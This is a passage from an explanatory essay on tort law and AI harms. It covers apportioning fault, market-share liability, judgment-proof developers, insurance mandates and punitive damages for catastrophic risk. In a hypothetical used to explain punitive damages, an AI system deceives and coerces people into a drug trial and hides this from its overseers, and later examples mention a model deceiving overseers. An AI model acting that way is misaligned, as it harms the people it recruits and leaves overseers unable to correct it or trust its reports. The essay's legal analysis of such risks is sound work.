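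Juries may also reduce a company's share of the blame by assigning some to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans recruited online to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping staged with a cloned voice, and 36 percent put some of the blame on the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the records that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. Participants answered the survey alone rather than deliberating as a jury, so the size of the effect in court is uncertain. Even a small shift could matter in a state where a victim who is 1 percent at fault recovers nothing. The researchers suggest a narrow exception imposing joint and several liability on those who deploy or use generative AI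 without reasonable care.

### When nobody knows which developer caused the injury

Dividing fault assumes that each defendant contributed to the same injury. Sometimes only one did, and nobody can tell which. For example, three developers, A, B and C, supply models to pharmacy apps, and each model answers a third of the customers' questions. Bad answers make 1,000 customers ill, at a cost of $100,000 each. Later tests indicate that A's model caused about 600 of the illnesses, B's 300 and C's 100, but the apps kept no record of which model answered which customer.

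Courts would ordinarily apply the more-likely-than-not test to each developer separately. For every customer, there is a 60 percent chance that A was responsible, so A may have to pay for all 1,000 illnesses. B pays nothing because the chance that it was responsible is only 30 percent. Some courts would reject a claim based only on statistics, in which case A would pay nothing either.

| | A | B | C |
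|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Paid under the more-likely-than-not rule | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| Paid in proportion to market share | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |
| Paid in proportion to the probability of causation | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million |

The rule gives B no financial reason to prevent its 300 illnesses, even if it could do so for $1 million. If A cuts its own cases from 600 to 390, it accounts for just under half of the 790 that remain, so its liability falls from $100 million to zero. A then saves nearly five times the $21 million of harm it prevented, and has no financial reason to prevent its other 390 illnesses.

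Market-share liability comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed a tumour many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug from an identical formula, and she could not tell which one had made her mother's pills. The court would let her proceed if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would then pay her damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing it did not make DES until after she was born.

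The majority expected that, across all the cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company could have to pay for an injury it very probably did not cause. He also thought the burden would fall unfairly on companies that claimants could sue in California. The Supreme Court of California later limited this liability. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), it decided that 10 percent of the market was not a substantial share. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), it held that each maker owes only its own share, so a claimant does not recover the shares of makers she cannot sue.

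Sales were a reasonable guide to harm because the formula was identical. AI models answer differently, and in the pharmacy example C's model is six times safer than A's, yet market-share liability charges both developers $33.3 million. If C halves its risk, it prevents 50 illnesses worth $5 million, but its bill falls by only $1.7 million because its competitors share the savings. This gives C more incentive to reduce risk than the more-likely-than-not rule, under which it saves nothing, but C will still turn down the precaution if it costs $2 million.

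Proportional liability makes each developer pay damages in proportion to the probability that it caused the injury. C would save the full $5 million, which gives it the right incentive. Each customer would recover her whole loss if all three developers paid, but only 30 percent if she could sue only B, even if B's model misled her. The rule also encourages lawsuits against developers with a 2 percent chance of being responsible, unless courts set a minimum probability. Legislators don't always accept the result. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), Britain's highest court made employers who had exposed a worker to asbestos liable only for their own shares of the risk. Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer, within months.

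Both rules need information that may not exist. To estimate each developer's share, an expert would have to know how often people used each model and test the versions that were running at the time, which the developers may have retired. If a company carelessly failed to keep logs, a court could presume the highest plausible share for it. That presumption would be harder to justify against a developer whose model people downloaded, because that developer never had logs to keep.

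Ramakrishnan points out that courts' relaxation of causation rules has mattered most in asbestos cases, although the DES litigation is better known. A developer choosing its precautions today cannot know whether judges will be as flexible about AI, so the possibility that they will probably gives it only a weak incentive to take care.

### Harms that cross borders

An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explains that he would have had to establish which country's courts could hear the case and which country's law applied. Winning in Australia might not have been enough, because a claimant must collect the money where the company keeps its assets. American courts will not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech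 as well as American law does, or the defendant would also have lost under American law.

A supply chain can also cross borders. In another of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The patients can sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. If the local company has little money, the lawsuit gives the patients little compensation and the American developer little incentive to prevent such harm.

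National borders also split up small claims that lawyers might otherwise combine. If the shopping assistant's ten million customers were spread evenly across fifty countries, the loss in each country would be $4 million. If a class action costs $5 million to bring, nobody would bring one in any country, although a single worldwide case would be worth $200 million.

Tran considers international compensation funds. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the vaccine-sharing programme Covax and its partners set up a scheme that paid people injured by vaccines without asking them to prove fault, including in countries with weak courts. A similar fund for AI could compensate patients who would never manage to sue an American company. Tran notes the objection that public money would then cover losses caused by companies that keep their profits. A fund would also do little to make developers careful unless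 they had to contribute more when their systems caused more harm.

### Harm to shared goods

Smuha separates harm to individuals, harm to groups and harm to society. A biased facial recognition system wrongs the person it misidentifies. It also harms the group of people with the same skin colour whom it treats the same way. Smuha argues that it harms everyone else too, including people it never scans, because everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally. Her other examples of harm to society are manipulation of voters, which damages democracy, and opaque decisions by officials, which weaken the rule of law.

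Private law has no obvious claimant for a general decline in the quality of information. A reader who trusts the news a little less has suffered no loss that tort law recognises. American federal courts also require claimants to have suffered a concrete injury themselves. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's software had compared names with a government list and wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims over the inaccurate files only for the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to businesses. Since a false terrorism alert that stayed in the agency's files was not a concrete injury, a general decline in the quality of information certainly isn't one.

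Consent causes another difficulty, which Smuha calls the egocentrism problem. Someone may consent to the use of her data in exchange for a free service, and so give up her own complaint, while a company uses the data to influence an election that affects everyone else. The damage may also take years to appear and come from many organisations, each of which contributed little.

Public nuisance comes closest of any part of tort law to protecting shared goods. It covers unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. Officials can sue to stop the interference or make the defendant clean it up, while a private person can usually sue only if she suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else. Courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends to products. A California appeal court ruled in 2017 that three companies had to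 help pay for removing lead paint they had promoted for use inside homes. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply public nuisance to the marketing of opioids.

An AI system that disabled a city's water supply would fit the traditional idea of a public nuisance reasonably well, but misinformation fits it badly. The American Law Institute's influential summary of tort law distinguishes a public right from each person's right not to be defrauded or defamed, so deceiving a million people is not automatically a public nuisance. A court would have to recognise a new public right to reliable information, and in the United States the constitutional protection of speech would be a serious obstacle.

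Smuha therefore looks to environmental law, which protects a shared interest even when no injured individual sues. She proposes public assessments of a system's effects before its use, an agency to monitor harm to society, and rights for anyone to obtain information and challenge public decisions about AI without showing personal harm. *Collective Societal Risks*, from Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, finds a similar gap in EU rules, which mostly cover illegal conduct or clear individual harm. Recommendation and ranking systems can change how people behave while remaining lawful. The agency wants regulators to make better use of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and does not ask for new legislation. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess risks to public debate and elections.

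Environmental law also shows that public enforcement after harm can protect something nobody owns. American law names government trustees who can claim damages for harm to wildlife and coastlines. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP agreed in 2016 to pay up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. A legislature could name a similar trustee for elections or public information, which would answer the objection that nobody has standing to sue.

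The trustee would still have to prove how much damage each developer did. Scientists can count dead birds and estimate what it costs to restore a marsh, but there is no comparable way to measure lost trust or the cost of restoring it. A fixed penalty for each fake news site would avoid this measurement, but the law would have to forbid such sites beforehand, and officials could impose the penalty without showing any harm. Penalties based on harm seem workable for a single large operation with visible effects, such as an AI-run campaign that sends voters to the wrong polling places.

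Liability after harm is much less suitable where a thousand companies each publish a little unreliable machine-written text. Removing any one company's text would make no noticeable difference, so no single company has clearly caused the gradual decline in the quality of public information. Weil's case for liability over a tax assumed that AI injuries would be easier to trace than climate damage. This decline is not easier to trace, so his reasoning favours a tax here, or a rule that applies to every publisher, such as a duty to label machine-written text.

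## Harms larger than a developer can pay for

A court can order a company to pay $200 billion in damages, but nobody can collect more than the company has. A defendant with too few assets to pay what it could owe is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this affects precautions. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident that does $100,000 of harm than one that does $30,000, since either would take everything he has. An electric utility with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even if the plant is not worth the risk, and might then spend too little on running it safely.

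When a developer often escapes liability, courts can make up for it by raising damages, but this does not work when the developer cannot pay. If the original award would already bankrupt the developer, quadrupling it adds no deterrence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, therefore distinguish injurers who escape detection from injurers who cannot pay, two groups that earlier writers had treated as one.

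### A $200 billion harm and a $5 billion developer

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model, without safeguards, has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety regime cuts the chance to 1 percent for $10 million, an advanced regime cuts it to 0.5 percent for $50 million, and a comprehensive regime cuts it to 0.1 percent for $200 million.

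The comprehensive regime is best for society. It costs $200 million and leaves $200 million of expected harm, for a total of $400 million, compared with about $2 billion for the basic regime. But a strictly liable developer can lose no more than its $5 billion. Under the basic regime, it has a 1 percent chance of losing that money, which is an expected loss of $50 million and brings its total cost to $60 million. Its total cost would be $75 million under the advanced regime and $205 million under the comprehensive one, so it chooses the basic regime. Moving to the comprehensive regime would prevent another $1.8 billion of expected harm but would reduce the developer's expected losses by only $45 million.

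| | No safeguards | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of safeguards | $0 | $10 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Chance of the harm | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Total cost to society | $4.0 billion | $2.01 billion | $1.05 billion | **$0.4 billion** |
| Developer's cost, strict liability | $100 million | **$60 million** | $75 million | $205 million |
| Developer's cost, negligence, courts require advanced | $100 million | $60 million | **$50 million** | $200 million |
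| Developer's cost, negligence, courts require comprehensive | $100 million | **$60 million** | $75 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would move to the advanced regime if it had more than $8 billion to lose, and to the comprehensive regime if it had more than $37.5 billion. It would therefore not need $200 billion to make the right choice.

### Whether negligence does better

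Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a company near insolvency better incentives than strict liability, because the company can escape liability altogether by taking reasonable care. Shavell proved a version of this. In his model, people take proper care under negligence once their assets reach a certain level, which is lower than the harm they might do. At that level, they would take less care under strict liability.

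In the example, this works if courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care. The developer can comply for $50 million or stay with the basic regime for $60 million, so it complies. If courts require the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million, so the developer stays with the basic one. Requiring the comprehensive regime therefore leads this developer to use weaker safeguards than requiring the advanced one would. Under negligence, the developer would adopt the comprehensive regime only if it had more than $30 billion, which is not much below the $37.5 billion needed under strict liability.

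These results assume that the developer cares only about its expected costs and knows the standard in advance, that courts apply the standard correctly, and that a developer that falls short is certain to pay. The favorable result reverses if the chance of having to pay is below 80 percent, because the basic regime then becomes cheaper than the advanced one. It also reverses if the developer is sure to lose in court with the basic regime but thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that a jury will find the advanced regime inadequate too.

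The victim might also fail to prove causation. The advanced regime would have prevented exactly half of the disasters that remain under the basic one, so she could not show from these figures alone that the missing safeguards more likely than not caused her loss.

Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both better regimes, depending on how closely courts' decisions track the reductions in risk. His figures support this for the advanced regime under good conditions, but not for the comprehensive regime, which costs more than the developer would expect to lose with no safeguards. He concedes elsewhere that the problem remains severe under negligence because of litigation costs, legal uncertainty and mistakes by courts.

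His argument is more persuasive for a rich developer. In another of his examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, but the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage after the safer release and $5 trillion after the riskier one. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to prefer the safer release, because either disaster would ruin it. Suppose it has $900 billion and would earn $500 million more from the riskier release. Its expected loss under strict liability is $9 billion either way. Under negligence, it would choose the safer release if this improved its chance of escaping liability after a disaster by about six percentage points, and the choice could plausibly sway a jury that much.

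Shavell assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) finds that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, because a company close to bankruptcy pays for safety partly with money that would otherwise go to its victims. This hardly matters when disasters are unlikely. The developer that spends $200 million on the comprehensive regime has $4.8 billion left to lose, but at a 0.1 percent risk this lowers its total expected cost only from $205 million to $204.8 million.

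### How much developers have to lose

Whether developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion, his estimate of the most commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. A sudden liability of that size could plausibly have bankrupted many of the start-ups, whose main assets were software, know-how and employees who could leave. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, which investors had valued at $300 billion in March 2025 but which was losing billions of dollars a year.

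These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI's annual revenue grew from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, according to Trout, and the company expected about $13 billion for 2025. A valuation is also a poor guide to what victims could collect, because it depends on future profits that a catastrophe might wipe out. But the prospect of losing that value gives the owners a reason to be careful, beyond the money the company already has. If bankruptcy would cost the owners of the $5 billion developer another $35 billion in future profits, they would have $40 billion at stake and would choose the comprehensive regime even under strict liability.

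Trout concludes that a shortage of assets is not the main reason frontier developers neglect catastrophic risks. He guesses that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to the race for market share, overconfident founders and safety research that competitors can copy. His conclusion rests on his judgment of developers' motives and concerns harms of around $20 billion. A harm of several trillion dollars would exceed the net assets of every company on his list.

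### Taking bigger risks when ruin is near

The prospect of a ruinous judgment can make a company more reckless, which Ramakrishnan calls a "gamble for resurrection." A developer that has already caused a disaster may wait years for the court's decision, and in the meantime it has little to lose by taking more risks.

Suppose a developer with $5 billion expects to owe $20 billion. It could rush out a new model that has a 10 percent chance of earning $30 billion and a 90 percent chance of earning nothing and doing another $10 billion of harm. The developer's owners would end up with nothing if it waited, but rushing gives them a 10 percent chance of keeping $15 billion. Rushing is therefore a good bet for them, even though it makes society $6 billion worse off on average. A company with $30 billion and the same expected liability would wait, because it would keep $10 billion by waiting and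 only $4 billion on average by rushing.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability might reduce this temptation. The developer would have some hope of winning the first case, and reckless behaviour in the meantime could turn the jury against it. He also argues that even if the government might rescue a failing developer, its officers and directors would expect to lose much more if it became insolvent, so they would still have a reason to gamble.

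### Making owners, investors and executives pay

A legislature could keep out companies that cannot pay by requiring every frontier developer to hold a minimum amount of assets or post a bond, which is money that the developer deposits or a guarantor promises before the model's release. The developer in the example would need another $32.5 billion before it had enough at stake to choose the comprehensive regime, and few companies of its size could find that much.

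Shavell objects that such a rule also shuts out companies that should be allowed to operate. A chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage but, because accidents are rare, cause only about $100,000 of harm on average. An owner who could pay the $100,000 and would run the plant fairly carefully might not have the $2 million in assets that the rule required. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, repeats the warning but finds that both requirements can improve decisions about safety. For frontier AI, the rule would favor the largest technology companies, which could meet it without changing anything they do.

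Courts could also make a developer's parent company or investors pay. Shareholders ordinarily lose only what they invested, so a large company could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Holding the parent liable would remove that advantage. Shavell explains that extending liability to another party reduces risk to the extent that the party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A cloud company that owns part of a developer and has a say in its releases may meet both conditions. One complaint that Ramakrishnan cites alleges that Microsoft approved the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut its testing short. A court that accepted such an allegation would have good reason to make the investor share the liability.

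A pension fund with a small stake has no such influence. Making it liable would provide more money for victims, but it would affect safety mainly by making it harder for risky developers to raise money. If lenders were liable, they would charge more interest, which could leave a developer with even less of its own money to lose.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures also consider making officers and directors personally liable for a catastrophe if the developer had not hired competent, independent investigators to look for risks of that kind. Another version would make them liable if the developer had not used a precaution that a comparable company used and that might well have prevented the disaster. No executive can pay $200 billion, so this would do little to compensate victims, but an executive facing personal ruin has a strong reason to spend the company's money on safety. Hiring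 investigators is also cheap and easy to verify, so executives would know how to avoid liability under the first version.

The threat would be weaker if the company could promise to reimburse her or buy insurance for her. Trout cites research finding that insurers of directors and officers often do little to prevent corporate misconduct. Shavell also mentions criminal punishment, since the prospect of prison can deter someone with no money left to lose. He notes, however, that criminal punishment is costly for society to impose.

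### When insurance makes a developer safer

If the $5 billion developer insured against the whole $200 billion, 97.5 percent of a fair premium would cover harm that the developer could not pay for itself, so it has little reason to buy full cover unless the law requires it. Shavell shows that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether the insurer can see how careful its customer is.

If the insurer can check the developer's safeguards, it can charge $2 billion for full cover with the basic regime and $200 million with the comprehensive one, so the developer chooses the comprehensive regime. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same whatever the developer does. The developer then drops even the basic regime to save $10 million, and the chance of disaster doubles from 1 to 2 percent. Insurance without inspection can therefore be worse for safety than no insurance. Shavell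 makes the same point about a utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy. The utility may cut back on inspections and training that it would have paid for if its own money had been at risk.

No insurer could sell a $200 billion policy. If the developer bought Trout's maximum of $20 billion in coverage, at a fair price based on inspection, it would pay premiums on that amount and still risk its own $5 billion. Its total costs would be $260 million with the basic regime, $175 million with the advanced one and $225 million with the comprehensive one, so it would choose the advanced regime. That is an improvement but not the best choice for society.

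Trout asks when insurers reduce risk and when they only spread its cost. He works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund the article. Insurers can inspect a customer, set safety conditions, charge careless customers more and make them pay part of each loss. They put the most effort into large policies, and people in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. An insurer covering a possible catastrophe also cannot wait to learn from accidents what to charge, because the first one might bankrupt it.

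Specialised insurers and mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, have the best record at making customers safer. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and bases part of each premium on what it finds. Competition can weaken such efforts, because once one insurer has paid to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price.

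Insurers with many small customers mostly pool losses rather than prevent them, because inspecting each one costs too much. They also do badly at prevention when injuries appear decades later, as with asbestos, since the careless company may no longer exist by the time anyone could raise its premium. Trout expects the worst incentives from public compensation funds that charge everyone the same rate. The US oil spill fund, for example, gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one.

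Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid liability instead of harm, as some cyber insurers have done by keeping damaging information out of court. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves less to argue about. He adds that under negligence, where courts look to industry practice, a single insurer covering the whole industry might prefer to keep safety standards low. Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence near insolvency concerns an uninsured developer. If the law required large, carefully priced policies, the developer would already have a reason to reduce the harms it could not pay for itself, and much of that argument would no longer apply.

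### What insurers will cover

Few commercial insurance policies mention AI harms. According to Trout, brokers in 2025 expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen up to then, such as false chatbot answers and copyright claims. An insurer could dispute coverage, but courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor. Insurers had begun writing AI exclusions, and in November 2025 a trade publication reported that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

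The exclusions for catastrophes are older and broader. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also cap the payout on any single claim. If an AI agent disabled a power grid, the developer would probably have to pay out of its own assets.

Trout warns that a badly designed mandate would not change this. If a law required many AI companies to carry about $100 million of coverage each and allowed the usual exclusions, insurers would compete to sell cheap policies that left out the worst risks. The largest developers would probably use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. A captive moves money around inside the company and has no independent reason to question the company's safety.

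He would instead require only the few developers at the frontier to insure, for at least about $2 billion each, against specified catastrophes that insurers could not exclude. Cover from captives, which are insurers that the developers own themselves, would not count. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. He expects that no insurer would cover more than $500 million unless the government intervened. He suggests encouraging the developers to form a mutual insurer, and threatening to make insurers set up a joint scheme if they do not.

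In the example, the price of a $2 billion policy would not be enough on its own to change the developer's choice. With a fair premium, the developer's total cost would be $80 million for the basic regime and $85 million for the advanced one. The policy would have to cover slightly more than $3 billion for the advanced regime to cost less. Trout's proposal therefore depends on the insurer also using inspections and conditions, or on policies well above his minimum.

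The policies are also hard to price, because an insurer has to estimate much the same risks that Weil thought too uncertain to tax. Trout finds that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have identified, even with little data, but often miss the ones nobody has thought of. The September 11 attacks and the long pandemic lockdowns caught them unprepared. He doubts that governments or other institutions do better. Cover for misuse is even harder to price, because the losses depend partly on what criminals decide to do.

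### Sharing the cost, as nuclear operators do

The nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of insurance in its early days, when no insurer would cover power plants. Trout describes how the government pressed insurers into offering policies. The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, caps liability, makes operators share the cost of a major accident, and provides a government backstop. Under the emergency plan, private insurers also pay immediate relief to people near the plant and send staff to handle their claims.

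A cap on liability affects precautions in the same way as a shortage of assets, because the company ignores any harm above the cap. Whether this matters depends on how high the cap is and who pays for harm below it. Suppose ten developers like the one in the example agree that each will pay $4 billion if any of them causes a disaster, and the law caps liability at the $40 billion total. Victims could collect eight times as much as they could from one developer alone. But the developer responsible would lose only $4 billion, less than the $5 billion it would lose without the scheme, so on its own it would still choose the basic regime.

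The other nine would have a reason to object, because they have $36 billion at risk from each member's mistakes. Moving one member from the basic to the comprehensive regime would save them $324 million in expected payments and cost that member only $190 million more in safeguards. Together, the nine would gain from requiring the comprehensive regime, or even paying for it, if they could check what each member did. A mutual with its own inspectors could check this, but AI developers guard their technical secrets from one another, and some might prefer a pool with lenient rules.

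In this scheme, victims would bear the cost of any harm above $40 billion unless the government paid. But developers that expected the government to pay would have less reason to worry about the largest disasters. Trout has proposed elsewhere that the government openly act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. This premium would in effect be a tax on AI risk and would be just as hard to set.

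Price-Anderson is better evidence that an industry can insure a catastrophic risk than that insurers can make the industry safe. The government also regulates nuclear operators' safety intensively, so it is hard to tell how much of their care is due to insurers' inspections. American Nuclear Insurers' engineers can inspect the same plant year after year, while an insurer of frontier AI would have to assess models that change within months.

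## Irreversible harms and damages for risks that did not materialise

The irreversibility of a harm is a separate problem from its size. A large developer could easily pay $10 million after its chatbot's advice kills someone, but the money would not bring that person back. If an AI agent wiped the records of a thousand banks, the damages might bankrupt the developer, yet the banks could restore most of the records from backups. Insurers and industry pools cannot undo a death, though they can help pay for a harm that is too large for one company.

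Some irreversible acts come well before any injury. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies people download, even if it learns the next day that the model helps with making weapons. A pathogen that has begun to spread is just as hard to take back. After human extinction or the collapse of government, there would be nobody to sue and no court to hear the case.

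### Deterrence without repair

Damages cannot repair an irreversible harm, but the threat of them can still deter it by influencing which precautions the developer takes. The expected payment has to match the loss, though, and American law undervalues death. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains that an estate can claim the dead person's hospital bills and lost wages from before the death, and close relatives can claim for what they lost. In almost every state, nobody can claim for the value of the life to the person who died. Regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules. Suppose a $2 million precaution would save a retired man with no dependants, whose death would cost the developer $500,000 in damages. The precaution is worth taking, but the developer would save money by skipping it.

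Taken literally, the same rules would set damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because no relatives would survive to lose anything. Weil doubts that a court would reach that result. He wants legislatures to include the value of the victim's own life in the damages.

### When the threat of payment comes too late

Extinction would kill the developer's owners too, so they have some reason to avoid it even without any law. Weil argues that this reason is far too weak. He imagines a company considering a release with a 50 percent chance of making it $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so the expected loss is $80 billion, compared with the company's expected gain of $50 billion. The release would be a bad bet for humanity, but the company would never have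 to pay damages for destroying the world.

Waiting for irreversible harm before acting also gives up the chance to learn more about the risk first. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a natural area. If better information may arrive later, an irreversible decision has an extra disadvantage, because whoever makes it can no longer act on that information.

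Publishing a model's weights has the same structure. Suppose publication would benefit society by $100 million in the first year and $500 million after that, but there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case criminals will use it to do $4 billion of harm after the first year. Publishing now has an average net benefit of $200 million. If the developer waits a year for tests that will show whether the model is dangerous, society loses the first year's $100 million, but the developer publishes only if the model is safe, for an average benefit of $450 million. If the developer could recall the weights, it could publish at once and withdraw them if the tests showed danger, for an average benefit of $550 million.

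A developer that received all the benefits and expected to pay for all the harm would wait. A developer with only $1 billion to lose would expect to pay $100 million, so it would value immediate publication at $500 million and publish. Courts have a similar difficulty because they mostly develop rules by deciding cases about harm that has already happened. When a court first rules that developers should have waited, the weights will already be public.

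### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil's solution, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is to make developers pay for catastrophic risks when something smaller goes wrong. Harvard Law School's announcement of his later talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), describes it alongside strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

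In Weil's main example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the staff. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. Weil argues that the company was lucky, because a system willing to deceive its overseers might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. If the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion. The participants would receive that amount in punitive damages, $20 million each, on top of their compensation.

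His post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one claimant's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the company to pay for. CP is the claimant's compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm from the system that the company could pay for. EP measures how far the precautions that would have protected the claimant would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve her expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10 percent. EA is the same measure averaged across all the harms the company could pay for.

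Suppose N is $1 billion and a model might cause two incidents, one in which it deceives its overseers and one in which a bug corrupts invoices. Each has a 20 percent chance of happening and would cause $50 million of harm, so CT is $20 million. If halving the risk of deception would halve the risk of catastrophe, while fixing the bug would not change the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1 for the deception and 0 for the bug, and EA is 0.5. The victims of the deception would share $5 billion in punitive damages, and the victims of the bug would get none.

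Weil would let legislatures send part of the money to an AI safety fund instead of the claimants, since deterrence depends on what the developer pays. This could weaken deterrence when cases settle. If the victims of the deception could keep only a tenth of the $5 billion, they would gain more from any settlement above $550 million than from winning in court. The developer would avoid most of the charge unless the fund also received a share of settlements.

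### How often warning incidents must happen

In a hypothetical case, a developer's model has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The only smaller incident it might cause would do $50 million of harm. With only one kind of smaller incident, EP equals EA and the weights cancel out.

If the incident has a 1 percent chance of happening, CT is $500,000. For the developer to expect to pay $1 billion, the punitive damages must be $100 billion, or 2,000 times the $50 million loss. If the chance is 20 percent, punitive damages of $5 billion, or 100 times the loss, are enough.

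These figures follow Weil's definition of CT as the harm the developer should have expected. Later in the same post, he says that estimating CT means working out how much harm the system has actually done. On that reading, the punitive damages would be only $1 billion. A developer with a 1 percent chance of an incident would expect to pay $10 million, a hundredth of the risk it created. The clinical-trial figures have the same problem, because Weil does not divide the $2 billion by the chance that the participants would be hurt, which a court would have to do for the damages to cover the whole risk.

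| Chance of the $50 million incident | Incidents per catastrophe | Punitive damages needed | Expected payment if the developer can pay $10 billion | Expected payment if courts allow nine times the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $100 billion | $100 million | $4.5 million |
| 10% | 1,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $45 million |
| 20% | 2,000 | $5 billion | $1 billion | $90 million |

The punitive damages needed equal the size of the catastrophe divided by the number of warning incidents expected for each catastrophe. Weil accepts in *Your AI Breaks It?* that punitive damages can therefore cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there are 1,000 incidents for every catastrophe, but only 10 times that amount if there are 10. He told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, so punitive damages could cover a $10 trillion catastrophe only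 if about 1,000 incidents were expected for each one.

He also told AXRP that his method can work without any warning incidents, as long as developers expect them. Both statements can be true. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance, an incident with a one-in-a-thousand chance is frequent enough, although it will probably never happen. But warning incidents must be far more likely than catastrophes, or the damages will exceed what any developer can pay.

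### Constitutional limits on the size of awards

American courts would probably reject even the $5 billion award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned $145 million in punitive damages for a couple who had received $1 million in compensation. The Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process, and that an equal amount might be the limit when the compensation was already substantial. Punitive damages of nine times the loss would cost the developer in the example $450 million, which is less than half of the $1 billion risk even if the incident were certain to happen.

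Some precedent is more favourable to Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of harm, partly because the defendant's scheme would have cost the victim far more if it had succeeded. But that larger loss would have fallen on the company that sued, whereas nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the lawsuit. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred states from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who were not parties to the case. A supporter of Weil could answer that no stranger has been injured and that the award charges the developer for creating a risk. A court might accept this, but the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would still be a problem.

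Judges would also have to drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness. Weil thinks they are unlikely to, and puts more hope in legislation, which would give developers the fair warning that due process requires. He admits that legislatures almost always make it harder to sue when they change tort law. He thinks AI could be an exception if legislators are already considering a ban or a pause, because liability would look moderate by comparison.

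### Estimating the risk

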